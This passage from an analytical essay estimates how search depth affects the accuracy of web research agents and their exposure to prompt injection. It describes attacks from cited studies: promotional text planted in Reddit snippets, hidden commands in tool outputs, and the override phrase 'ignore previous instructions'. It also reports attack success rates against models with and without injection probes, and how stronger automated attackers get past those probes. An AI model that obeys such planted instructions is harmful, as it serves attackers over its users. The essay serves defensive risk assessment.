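| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.3% | 65.2% | 82.4% | $0.20 to $0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.7% | 57.0% | 74.0% | $0.02 to $0.10 |

For Claude Opus 5, raising the turn limit from 1 to 5 added an average of 7.7 points per added turn, and raising it from 5 to 25 added 1.1. The gains shrink but show no sign of a plateau by 25 turns. On OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* leaderboard, the 95% confidence range for the top score is 86.2% to 91.3%. The ten best results come from runs of 99 to 1,241 questions, so the points on a curve may not be based on the same questions. This flaw is too small to explain gains of 17 points or more.

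The curve is different for easier questions. *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (2026) found that gains stopped after about three searches on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, three older sets of factual questions. Not all hard questions benefit from long searches, either. On Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are hard even for specialists, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same with 25 turns as with one, but the 25 turns cost three times as much.

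Much longer searches can still improve BrowseComp scores. In *Search More, Think Less* (2026), an agent with a larger budget scored 48.6%, averaging 150.7 steps. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 alone, with up to 10 million tokens per question, and in teams. A team of ten copies scored 93.6%, 3.1 points more than the best single agent.

How long extra searches keep helping also depends on the software around the model. *Programmatic Search Agents* compares the standard agent with a redesigned one that uses the same model. The redesigned agent scored about 4 points lower at a budget of 10 decisions but 12 to 13 points higher at budgets of 30 to 50, so testing only at 10 would have favored the worse agent for long searches.

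### Estimating the useful depth from logged runs

A developer who already has logs of long runs can get a first estimate without running the agent again. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for six agents on the 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus. Human annotators had marked the documents sufficient to work out each answer, so the logs show when an agent first retrieved one.

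The highest accuracy a budget of $K$ searches could keep is the number of correct runs in which such a document arrived by search $K$, plus the number of correct runs in which none ever arrived, divided by the total number of runs, including the wrong ones. Correct runs in which none arrived count because the agent managed without one. For example, suppose 60 of 100 runs were correct, and a sufficient document arrived within 20 searches in 52 of them, later in 6, and never in 2. A budget of 20 would then keep accuracy at 54% at best, or 90% of what the full runs achieved.

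Across the six agents, a budget of 20 searches kept at most 86% to 92% of full accuracy, and a budget of 40 kept at most 97% to 99.8%. These are upper limits because an agent may have the right document and still need more searches to recognize it. To test that, a developer can use Xie and colleagues' method of making the agent answer from shortened logs, this time including the questions it got wrong. The last step is to run the agent again at the two or three most promising budgets, because an agent that knows its budget may search differently, as the one Liu, Wang and colleagues tested did.

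Nobody has marked the right documents on the open web, so for a further test on 200 BrowseComp questions, Liu, Zhu and colleagues had a language model judge whether each search had turned up an important new fact and whether the facts together were sufficient. This is practical to do on a company's own logs, although the judge can be wrong. The developer should sort the logs by type of task first, because a single average over phone-number lookups and literature surveys would be misleading for both.

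The logs show that 77.5% to 93.6% of searches in the main test found no new relevant document. Some of these searches may still have been useful, for example by ruling out a wrong candidate. But runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, and in about half or more of them the agent never found a sufficient document. Better searching would have helped these agents more than longer searching. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, got 74.1% right with a median of 14 searches, while gpt-oss-120b got 38.0% right with a median of 33.

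### A cost the measures leave out

TPC counts tokens and searches. Liu, Wang and colleagues instead use actual prices, adding the cost of tokens to the fees for searching and opening pages. Neither measure depends on who wrote the pages, nor do the penalties that some developers use in training.

Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) partly account for source quality in *DeepStress*. They feed agents artificial documents whose trustworthiness, relevance and accuracy they control. They then divide a measure of the tokens and searches used by a score that gives partial credit for declining to answer when the documents are unreliable. However, reading a dangerous page adds no more to that measure than reading a safe one.

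A developer also can't infer exposure from the number of steps, because agents make different numbers of tool calls per step. The agent in *Search More, Think Less* averaged 3.5 calls per step. If that average held at its largest budget, its 150.7 steps contained more than 500 calls. An earlier MiroThinker agent took 206 steps, but at one call per step it would have made only about 206 calls.

Each search in OpenRouter's tests returned ten results. On BrowseComp with a limit of 25 turns, correct runs averaged 10.3 searches and wrong ones 19.7, so the models saw an average of about 100 results in a correct run and 200 in a wrong one.

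## Counting the hostile and unreliable pages an agent meets

An agent that sees 100 or 200 search results in one task will probably see some that strangers can edit. To estimate the risk, a developer needs to count, from the agent's logs, how many such pages it meets as it keeps searching, and survey the web to find out how often pages are hostile or misleading.

### What to count in the logs

The log should include every result the search tool returned, even those the agent never opened or cited, because one sentence in a snippet can change a report. For each result, the developer needs the address, the number of the search that returned it, its position in the list, and the text the model received. The text needs to be saved because a page such as a forum thread may change before anyone investigates.

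The basic count is the number of different pages an agent meets per task. Multiplying it by the share of those pages that the public can edit gives the number of editable pages per task. For example, if ten searches return 100 results from 60 different pages, and the public can edit 20% of those pages, the agent has met 12 pages where a stranger could have left content aimed at the agent.

The developer should also check whether the same pages keep turning up. Zhang and colleagues define a page's recurrence as the share of a set of related questions for which the agent retrieves that page. If a Reddit thread turns up for 7 of 10 antivirus questions, its recurrence is 0.7. An attacker would want to post in that thread, so the developer should check it first.

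To see how a larger search budget affects exposure, a developer can pick a set of pages, such as all Reddit threads, and plot the share of tasks in which the agent has met at least one of them after one search, two searches and so on. This exposure curve can go on the same chart as the accuracy curve. It is also easier to get from old logs, because they already record which pages the agent had met by the tenth search, while measuring accuracy at that point requires a new answer from the model.

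### Three research systems and 176 questions

The most detailed published counts come from Zhang and colleagues, whose antivirus and restaurant tests were part of a larger experiment. They began with 230 questions on 199 topics. They chose topics that people tend to ask forums about and where someone could profit from changing the answer. A model rephrased these into 4,334 questions, and the researchers drew 11 clusters at random, with 176 questions in all. The clusters cover topics like canceling Comcast, choosing a dating app and investing in cryptocurrency. A random sample of the questions people ask web agents would probably lead to fewer forum pages.

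The researchers ran the questions through three open-source deep research systems, all using the same Google search service and GPT-4o-mini. STORM researches a topic from three perspectives, with three rounds of questions each. Co-STORM stages a conversation between several agents, and OmniThink builds a branching map of the topic. The researchers counted a page as user-generated if it came from one of eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia. This leaves out small forums and the comment sections of ordinary websites, so the counts probably understate how many of the pages strangers could write on.

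For the attack, the researchers found the user-generated page that each system had retrieved most often in each cluster. Whenever a search returned that page, they added about 13 words to its snippet to recommend an invented product or service.

| | STORM | Co-STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different pages per question | 28.4 | 12.5 | 5.9 |
| Share that is user-generated | 18.7% | 16.7% | 23.4% |
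| User-generated pages per question | 5.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Runs that met the altered page (exposure) | 76.2% | 60.6% | 57.4% |
| Reports naming the invention, after exposure (adoption) | 48.6% | 50.6% | 37.8% |
| Reports naming the invention, all runs | 37.1% | 30.7% | 21.7% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. For STORM, 0.762 × 0.486 = 0.37.

Exposure depended heavily on the topic. In the cluster on canceling Comcast, STORM retrieved 48 user-generated pages for more than one question. In the clusters on supplements for muscle and weight loss, the three systems each found at most two such pages, and the attack almost never reached them. Adoption also varied by topic. After exposure, the systems recommended a fake roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but a fake cryptocurrency in at most 30%.

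A follow-up experiment shows that exposure depends on the choice of questions. After a draft of the paper came out, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements reported real attacks of this kind and changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then ran Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from supplement forums. It met the altered content in 99 runs (21.5%) and recommended the nonexistent compound in 46 (10%). Adoption was 46.5%, close to the 50.6% in the main experiment, so the lower success rate came almost entirely from lower exposure. The questions in the main experiment were mostly rephrasings of each other, which made a single page more likely to recur. One altered page should reach a smaller share of the varied questions that real users ask.

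In the main experiment, the added words made up about a third of the altered snippet, which might seem to favor the attacker. The researchers therefore also gave the systems whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with some 130 words of promotion at the end. The promotion made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of all the text retrieved. Diluting the false claim with honest text from the same thread gave little protection. After exposure, Co-STORM still named the invention in 52.5% of reports, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%.

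### Exposure rises more slowly than the page count

STORM retrieved 4.8 times as many pages per question as OmniThink and 3.8 times as many user-generated ones, yet it met the altered page only 1.3 times as often. This is much less than a simple model would predict. If each retrieved page had the same independent chance $q$ of being the altered one, the chance of exposure over $n$ pages would be

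$$\Pr[E] = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

OmniThink's 57.4% over 5.9 pages implies that $q$ is about 13.5%. At that rate, STORM's exposure over 28.4 pages would be 98%, but it was 76.2%. This is probably because a popular thread comes up in the first few searches or not at all. Later searches cover other parts of the topic and return other pages.

When the researchers altered every page in a Reddit community or similar section of a website, systems with higher page counts didn't always meet altered content more often. OmniThink, with 5.9 pages per question, met it in 86.4% of runs, while Co-STORM, with 12.5, did so in 66.7%.

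These comparisons don't show what happens when one agent searches longer, because the three systems write different queries and select text differently, and the altered page often differed between them. A proper test would run one system at several search budgets with the same page altered throughout.

The results also assume a single attacker. That assumption fits a company promoting one product, but a popular topic may attract many people who each write on a different thread. Exposure should follow the number of editable pages more closely as attackers spread their claims more widely. STORM retrieved 163 user-generated pages that recurred within a cluster, while OmniThink retrieved 40. Altering three pages instead of one raised STORM's exposure to 87.5% and OmniThink's to 78.7%.

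GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and is weak by current standards. A newer model might well adopt less of what it reads, so I trust the adoption rates less than the exposure rates. Exposure depends partly on the model's queries, but also on the search engine, which stays the same when the model improves.

Commercial agents differ widely in how often they cite user-generated pages. On the same 176 questions, OpenAI's deep research agent cited 748 pages, three of them user-generated. Google's Gemini Deep Research cited 5,157, of which 623 were user-generated, or about 3.5 per question. It cited one YouTube video about canceling Comcast's Xfinity service for 19 different questions. Zhang and colleagues could see only what these two agents cited, so OpenAI's agent may have encountered many more than three user-generated pages. Still, its reports show that an agent can write cited reports on these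 topics while hardly ever citing user-generated pages.

### Blocking and screening editable pages

A developer can reduce this exposure by blocking platforms where anyone can post. Zhang and colleagues blocked all eight of these platforms in Co-STORM and ran the questions again. The system didn't search further to replace the lost pages, so the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and citations fell from 14.9 to 12.9. A grading model scored the reports 4.26 out of 5, down from 4.30.

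The paper's abstract describes blocking as harmful to report quality, which is strong wording for a drop of 0.04. The researchers argue that the grader mainly rewards how well the model writes up whatever it has, and that its scores would barely reflect the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, but it means we still don't know how much blocking harms the reports. I expect the harm to be small for a question about drug interactions and larger for one about reaching a cable company's cancellation desk. Blocking also doesn't protect the agent from hacked websites or from forums that aren't on the list.

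A language model could also check each snippet for signs of manipulation. Checking only the user-generated pages would take 5.3 extra model calls per question in STORM, 2.1 in Co-STORM and 1.4 in OmniThink, which is 7% to 11% more than they already make. Checking every page would take 33% to 61% more. The number of extra calls rises in proportion to the number of pages. The researchers calculated these increases but give no figures for how many altered snippets the checks would catch.

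They did test a filter that needs less computation, based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. Such filters can catch attacks made of garbled strings. The researchers tried three versions on 300 altered snippets and 300 clean ones of similar length. The versions scored between 0.615 and 0.675, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The altered snippets were also more fluent than the clean ones, so a filter that discards surprising text would tend to remove genuine posts and keep the promotional ones.

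Checking the finished report didn't work either. Reports with the fake recommendation had an average similarity of 0.86 to 0.89 to clean reports on the same question, while pairs of clean reports from the same cluster scored only 0.72 to 0.80. That comparison overstates how hard the attack is to detect, because reports on differently worded questions naturally vary more. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer baseline. Even so, an operator whose agent has just read an altered page has no clean report to compare with.

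### Planted text that the agent never reaches

A hostile page does nothing if the agent finishes before reaching it. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, measured how often this happens. Rashidi gave an agent running GPT-4o-mini 20 office tasks, such as summarizing a financial report, each designed around three tool calls. In each set of trials, Rashidi hid a command in the tool output at a different position, from the first to the fifth.

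| Position of the hidden command | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that reached it, out of 20 | 18 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Trials in which the attack succeeded | 12 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The agent often missed the command because it already had its answer. When asked about the week's meetings, it read the calendar and replied without opening the contact list that held the command. These missed encounters explain most of the drop in successful attacks from the first position to the second. From the second to the third, the agent encountered the command just as often but obeyed it less, though this could be chance because there were only seven encounters at each position.

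Rashidi also changed the cap on the agent's turns. With the command in the first position, the attack succeeded in 60% of trials under a cap of three, 60% under five and 65% under seven. In the second and third positions it succeeded in 20% and 10% whatever the cap. (An overview figure in the paper gives 10% for a cap of three at the first position, but the detailed results and the abstract contradict it.)

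A search cap reduces exposure only when the agent would otherwise have exceeded it, as a deep research agent with forty searches ahead of it might. These tasks needed three calls at most, so even the lowest cap left the agent enough room to finish, and the experiment doesn't show that search budgets have no effect on exposure. It also used a fixed set of office tools, most of them unrelated to web search, with invented outputs.

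The same tests show why a low attack success rate can mislead. Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out a hidden command. But when the command was in the first position, it made no tool calls in 9 of the 20 trials, so it could have resisted at most 11 attacks. Many safety tests avoid this problem by guaranteeing exposure. Dong and colleagues, for example, always put their unreliable page among the results of the agent's first search. This lets them measure what an agent does with a bad page, but not how often it would find one.

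Within a single website, exposure depends on where the attacker writes. In *WebTrap*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a test site where agents start at the top and click down to a page that answers a question. The site had 1,022 pages, excluding the answer pages and the page where the attacks begin. In runs without an attack, agents visited 68 of these pages at least 10% of the time, only 26 at least 30% of the time, and three in every run. A similar environment made of folders had 2,608 locations, of which agents visited 83 at least 10% of the time and 29 at least 30% of the time.

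A comment on a random page of that site would therefore rarely reach an agent, while a comment on a page that every route crosses would always reach one. The exact percentages depend on the artificial layout and on a rule against using search boxes or typing in addresses. But many real sites also lead visitors through a few main pages, and operators should check whether strangers can post on those pages.

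### How common bad pages are

The counts so far cover pages that someone could alter or that researchers altered themselves. To estimate how many pages are already unreliable, Dong and colleagues took 1,000 invented user profiles, had GPT-4.1 write a likely search for each, and collected up to ten top Google results per search. GPT-4.1 judged that 380 of the 8,933 results (4.3%) probably came from content farms, sites that publish shallow articles to attract search traffic.

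At a rate of 4.3%, an agent that sees 100 results meets about four from content farms, and one that sees 200 meets eight or nine. If they were spread evenly, the chance of meeting at least one would be 35% in ten results and 99% in a hundred. But they probably cluster by topic, so some tasks would return many and others none. The rate is also only a rough guide to unreliability, since respectable sites make errors too and not everything on a content farm is wrong.

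Ordinary search results can change an agent's answers even when nobody has planted a page. Dong and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without search. Its answer changed in 46 cases, and in most of them it became more willing to accept a risky treatment, often after retrieving sources such as anecdotal blogs.

Hidden commands are far rarer. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages collected by the public web archive Common Crawl in October 2025 for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then reviewed the matches, because many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages from 285 websites, or about 8 pages per million.

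If search results contained injections at the same rate, an agent that sees 200 results per task would meet an injection in about 1 of every 600 tasks. Content farms would be roughly 5,000 times as common. A large operator's agents would still meet injections every day, at a rate of about 800 per 100 million results.

Most of these injections would do a research agent's user little harm. Khodayari and colleagues sorted 15,387 injections by purpose, including some from two other sources. More than half were meant to disrupt the model, for example by making it produce nonsense. Thousands more were meant to protect personal data or copyrighted text, or to expose visitors that are bots. Only 1,521 promoted something, such as a product, a source or a job applicant, and 13 were meant to extract secrets or system prompts. At least 45% of the injections in the Common Crawl data were in HTTP headers,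 technical information that a server sends along with a page, so they don't reach the model if the agent's software passes on only the page's text.

The true rate of injections is probably higher than 8 per million. The search missed unfamiliar wording, other languages, much of social media, and websites that show hostile text only to AI agents. User comments accounted for 1.8% of the injections found in Common Crawl, which may partly reflect the missing social media. The archive also isn't a sample of what agents read, because a search engine returns some pages constantly and others never.

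The number also seems to be growing. Google scanned several versions of the same archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gives no absolute rate and describes most of the injections it found as pranks and experiments by individual website owners. Injections tend to stay up for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues found copies of some affected pages from a year earlier, and 65.8% of those pages already had the injection. A list of known hostile pages would therefore remain useful for months, but it would not cover pages that nobody has found yet.

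### Whether deeper results are worse

Long searches would be more dangerous if later results were less reliable than earlier ones, but nobody seems to have measured whether they are. Dong and colleagues collected only top-ten results and gave no breakdown by position.

The closest evidence comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who found that injection rates were lower on the 10,000 most popular domains and rose sharply beyond the 100,000th. An agent that reaches obscure websites would therefore encounter more injections per page. But an agent's thirtieth search is often a new query, and its top results may come from well-known sites. Even near the top of the ranking, job boards and shopping sites had higher injection rates.

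Attackers also have good reason to aim for the first page of search results. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered. Both manipulated search engines into ranking hostile sites highly, so an agent could have met either site on its first search. One site posed as the documentation for a Python library and told coding agents to buy a $3 license key with cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings.

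A developer can test this on their own logs by grading a sample of pages for reliability and comparing those from the first five searches with those from the twentieth onward. If 4% of early pages are unreliable, the developer needs about 1,900 pages in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%. Detecting a rise in prompt injections from 8 to 16 per million pages would take about three million pages in each group, which only a large operator could collect.

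## Estimating the chance that a hidden instruction takes over

A hidden instruction takes over an agent when the model reads it and carries it out. The chance that an agent reads one depends on the share of pages it visits that are hostile. The chance that it then obeys depends mostly on the model, its safeguards and the attacker's skill. Published attack success rates range from zero to more than 90%, sometimes for the same model.

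### Adding up the risk over many pages

Let $p$ be the share of pages that are hostile, and let $q$ be the chance that a hostile page succeeds once the model has read it. The chance that any one page takes over the agent is $pq$, and the chance that it doesn't is $1-pq$. If the pages are independent of each other, the agent gets through $n$ of them safely with probability $(1-pq)^n$. The chance of at least one takeover is therefore

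$$\Pr[\text{takeover}] = 1 - (1 - pq)^n$$

Suppose that 1 page in 1,000 is hostile and that the model follows the hidden instructions on 30% of the hostile pages it reads. The chance of a takeover is then about 0.3% for an agent that reads 10 pages, 0.9% for 30 pages and 8.6% for 300. If the model follows the instructions on only 0.2% of hostile pages, the chances fall to 0.002%, 0.006% and 0.06% (about 1 task in 1,700).

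As long as $npq$ is well below 1, the risk is close to $npq$, so halving any of the three numbers roughly halves the risk. In this example, cutting the search from 300 pages to 10 lowers the risk about 29-fold. Switching from the 30% model to the 0.2% model lowers it about 143-fold, and the agent can still read all 300 pages.

A hostile share of 1 in 1,000 is more than 100 times what Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl. It is more realistic for a topic that attackers have targeted than for the web as a whole. At the Common Crawl rate of 8 per million, even the 30% model would have a risk of only 0.07% over 300 pages.

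### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that $p$ and $q$ are the same for every page and that what happens on one page doesn't affect the next, but neither assumption is quite true.

The count $n$ should include each page only once, because an agent that gets the same forum thread from five searches has seen only one page. Even then, the formula can give too high an estimate, as it did for STORM's exposure in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

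Hostile pages probably also cluster by topic. Suppose that 1% of pages are hostile on a tenth of topics and no pages are hostile on the rest, which keeps the overall share at 1 in 1,000. With $q$ at 30%, the average risk is still 0.3% over 10 pages, but over 300 pages it is 5.9% instead of 8.6%. That average is a poor estimate for any one user, because the risk over 300 pages is 59% for someone who asks about an affected topic and zero for everyone else. Hostile pages can also cluster within a task, because one can link to others by the same author.

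Several attacks may exploit the same weakness in a model. If a trick works on the model once, it will probably work again, and if it fails once, a second copy adds little risk. In the extreme case, where the model obeys either every hostile page in a task or none of them, the risk over 300 pages is 7.8%, compared with 8.6% if each attack succeeds or fails independently. The difference is small because an agent that reads 300 pages meets only 0.3 hostile ones on average, so it rarely meets a second. On a topic where 1% of pages are hostile, it meets three on average, and the risk is 29% in the extreme case, compared with 59% if the attacks are independent.

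The formula also fails for targeted attacks. If an attacker plants a command on a page that appears in search results for 70% of questions on a topic, and the command succeeds 30% of the time, the risk is 21%. An agent that stops after ten pages has probably already read the command, so a shorter search would barely reduce the risk.

The value of $q$ may also change as the context fills up, though Rashidi's agent met too few late commands to establish a trend.

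### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security weaknesses, measures how an attacker's success rate rises with the number of attempts. Each attempt uses a hostile text, so $p$ is 1, and the formula for $k$ attempts becomes $1-(1-q)^k$. Gray Swan's measurements therefore provide a real-world check on the compounding.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from an older Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has newer figures for several models, and VentureBeat reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface.

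| Model | Success after 1 attempt | Attempts | Success observed | Success predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

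The prediction is too high in every row. Rounding doesn't explain even the smallest gaps, because the formula predicts at least 2.2% after 15 attempts for a rate that rounds to 0.2%, and at least 6.5% for one that rounds to 0.5%. The formula is still a fair guide for ten or fifteen attempts at a low success rate, but it is badly wrong for a hundred attempts.

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attacker has a 7.5% chance per attempt in 63% of cases and no chance in the other 37%. The overall success rate would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, which is almost exactly what Gray Swan found for Opus 4.5. Other mixtures would also fit, but all of them include a large group of cases in which an attacker almost always fails even after a hundred attempts.

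Anthropic's results for Opus 5 show this concentration. In one test, an attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which the model controlled a computer, and succeeded in 0.54% of them, or about 15 out of 2,800. All of these successes were in one scenario, but if the attempts had been independent, they would have been spread over about nine. In a browser test of the model without safeguards, about 48 of 1,290 attempts succeeded. These successes were in 11 of the 129 scenarios, compared with about 40 expected if the attempts had been independent.

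VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 differ greatly by setting. On a graphical interface, 78.6% of attackers succeeded against the model, but all 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment.

### Why fifteen attempts are not fifteen pages

The "2.0% after 15 attempts" figure is the risk from reading 15 hostile texts, not any 15 pages. If 1 page in 1,000 is hostile, an agent has to read about 15,000 pages to encounter 15 hostile ones, which is 50 tasks of 300 pages each.

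In these tests, the attacker also aims at a particular scenario, while the author of a web page usually doesn't know what the user asked, which model is reading the page or what tools it has. The attacker can try something else when an attempt fails, but a page normally gets one chance per task.

However, unlike separate attempts, pages in one task share a context. A model that has just recognized a crude command might be more suspicious of the next page. Or one page might make another's instruction more believable, say by describing a fake "verification step" that the second page then includes as a command. Tests that restart the scenario for each attempt can't measure either effect.

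Repeated attempts are a better model for an operator with many users. A hostile page that stays up for a month can attack every agent that visits, and its author can rewrite it if the attacks fail. At a success rate of 0.2%, 10,000 visits would produce about 20 takeovers, even though each user's risk would be small. This is one reason PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* is right to describe an adaptive attacker's 1% success rate as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

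### Current rates by model and setting

Anthropic publishes detailed attack success rates for its own models and some for its rivals' models. The most useful comparison is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with UK AISI and others. It uses attacks from public competitions that worked on several models. The attacks are meant to make an agent leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make a payment. The tasks involve coding, using software tools and operating a graphical interface, but not long web searches.

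Anthropic's browser test is closer to what a web agent does. It has 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each. Anthropic chose scenarios where the agent always views the attack, so the rate estimates $q$ alone.

The table combines Anthropic's July figures with those it published in September with Claude Fable 5.1. A dash doesn't always mean nobody ran the test. For example, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in the browser and found it at least as robust there as Fable 5. The browser rates are for models with extended thinking on.

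| Model | Benchmark, 15 attempts (July) | Benchmark, 15 attempts (September) | Browser, per attempt, no safeguards | Browser scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% | 3.70% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – | 29.7% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – | 31.5% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – | 0.93% | 0 of 129 |
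| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% | – | – |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – | – | – |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust competing model in September. Most of the others had attack success rates between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but the test setup doesn't seem to favor Claude. Gray Swan ran the September tests. The Claude models had no protection specific to prompt injection, while the competing models ran on public services that may have had some.

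The safeguards in the last column are Anthropic's "auto mode", in which probes inspect each tool result for hidden instructions before the model acts on it, and a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. No attack got past both and took over Opus 5, whether extended thinking was on or off.

A model's rank on one test doesn't reliably predict its rank on another. Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the benchmark, but without safeguards attackers hijacked it about 30 times as often in the browser. Newer models aren't always safer. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* lists Mythos Preview at 5.9% and the later Mythos 5 at 29.7%. A developer estimating $q$ for a web agent should start from the browser figures.

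OpenAI has published less that a developer could use to estimate this chance. According to VentureBeat, the GPT-5.5 system card has only one section on prompt injection, which covers known attacks against connectors (links between the model and other services). OpenAI has released newer models than GPT-5.6 Sol, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so the 20.0% figure may no longer apply to its best model.

Several Claude models are newer than those in the table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, though Anthropic also warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) simply calls it more resistant than Opus 5. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews a system card that has its own section on prompt injection, and for anyone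 deploying Fable 5.2, that section is a better source of rates than the figures for 5.1.

Small models matter too, because some research agents have a cheaper model read each page and pass on a summary. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 has improved at resisting hidden instructions.

A web agent may read a page with a different model from the one the developer selected. When a classifier suspects a cybersecurity or biology risk, Anthropic's service can pass a request for Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8. In one coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Attackers succeeded in 9.77% of those, and in none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. On Gray Swan's benchmark the switch made no real difference, and it was much rarer outside coding. Still, an attacker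 might try to trigger the switch by adding text about hacking to a page. Developers should measure $q$ for the whole system, including any substitute model.

### Whether near-zero rates make the page count unimportant

If $q$ is really close to zero, the number of pages an agent reads hardly affects this risk. With 1 hostile page in 1,000 and $q$ at 0.2%, going from 30 pages to 300 adds about 0.05 percentage points to the chance of a takeover. Reading the extra pages could add many points of accuracy on a hard question, though a takeover may do much more damage than a wrong answer. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who calls Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes a stronger claim in its title, but the zero it reports applies only with auto mode on. The article also cites OpenAI's admission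 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The main objection to these rates is that they come from fixed collections of attacks, and a serious attacker would develop new ones. Anthropic warns that such collections can give a false sense of security. For example, in its September figures, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark, the success rate after 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% against Opus 5 and from 2.8% to 6.5% against Claude Fable 5. Gray Swan also finds that models do worse when attackers in its competitions have had the chance to work on them, so Anthropic stopped reporting rates for models that the recent competitions had targeted.

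A much larger jump came from a better attacker. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade, its automated system that learns to write injections, for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5 in coding tasks, the old version had succeeded in 2.68% of attempts. The new one succeeded in 90.93%, and at least once in all 40 scenarios. With Anthropic's probes switched on, it still succeeded in 18.21% of attempts. The older Opus 4.8 probably answered some of these requests, as it had answered 57% of those in the earlier test, so the 18.21% may not reflect Opus 5 alone, but it is the rate an attacker would face against the system as tested.

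The formula's estimate for Opus 5 depends heavily on which test the rate comes from. Each row assumes 300 pages and a rate of 1 hostile page per 1,000.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Success per attempt | Chance of a takeover in 300 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, July | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| Benchmark, September | 0.4% | 0.12% |
| Browser, no safeguards | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, with probes | 18.2% | 5.3% |
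| Coding, stronger attacker, no probes | 90.9% | 24% |

The bottom two rows are not forecasts for web agents, because the tasks involved coding rather than browsing. Gray Swan also let Shade train on the same 40 scenarios it was then tested on, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls this setup highly permissive, since real attackers don't know the details of the system they are attacking and are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly.

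But an attacker on the web has some of these advantages. Anyone can buy access to the same models, build a rough copy of a common task, such as comparing antivirus products, and practice on it without the real agent's operator seeing the failures. The attacker can't easily copy the operator's system prompt, tools and safeguards, so a practiced attack should be less effective in the real setting, though these tests don't show by how much.

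A few skilled attackers can change the result, because the formula uses the average $q$ over all the hostile pages that an agent meets, and a few very effective pages can dominate that average. Suppose ordinary hostile pages succeed 0.2% of the time and expert ones 91%. The total risk doubles if just 1 hostile page in about 450 is expert work. If the probes hold the expert success rate to 18%, it doubles at 1 in about 90. Few of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found aimed at profit, so most of the people who wrote them had little reason to practice, unlike the few who want money from a takeover.

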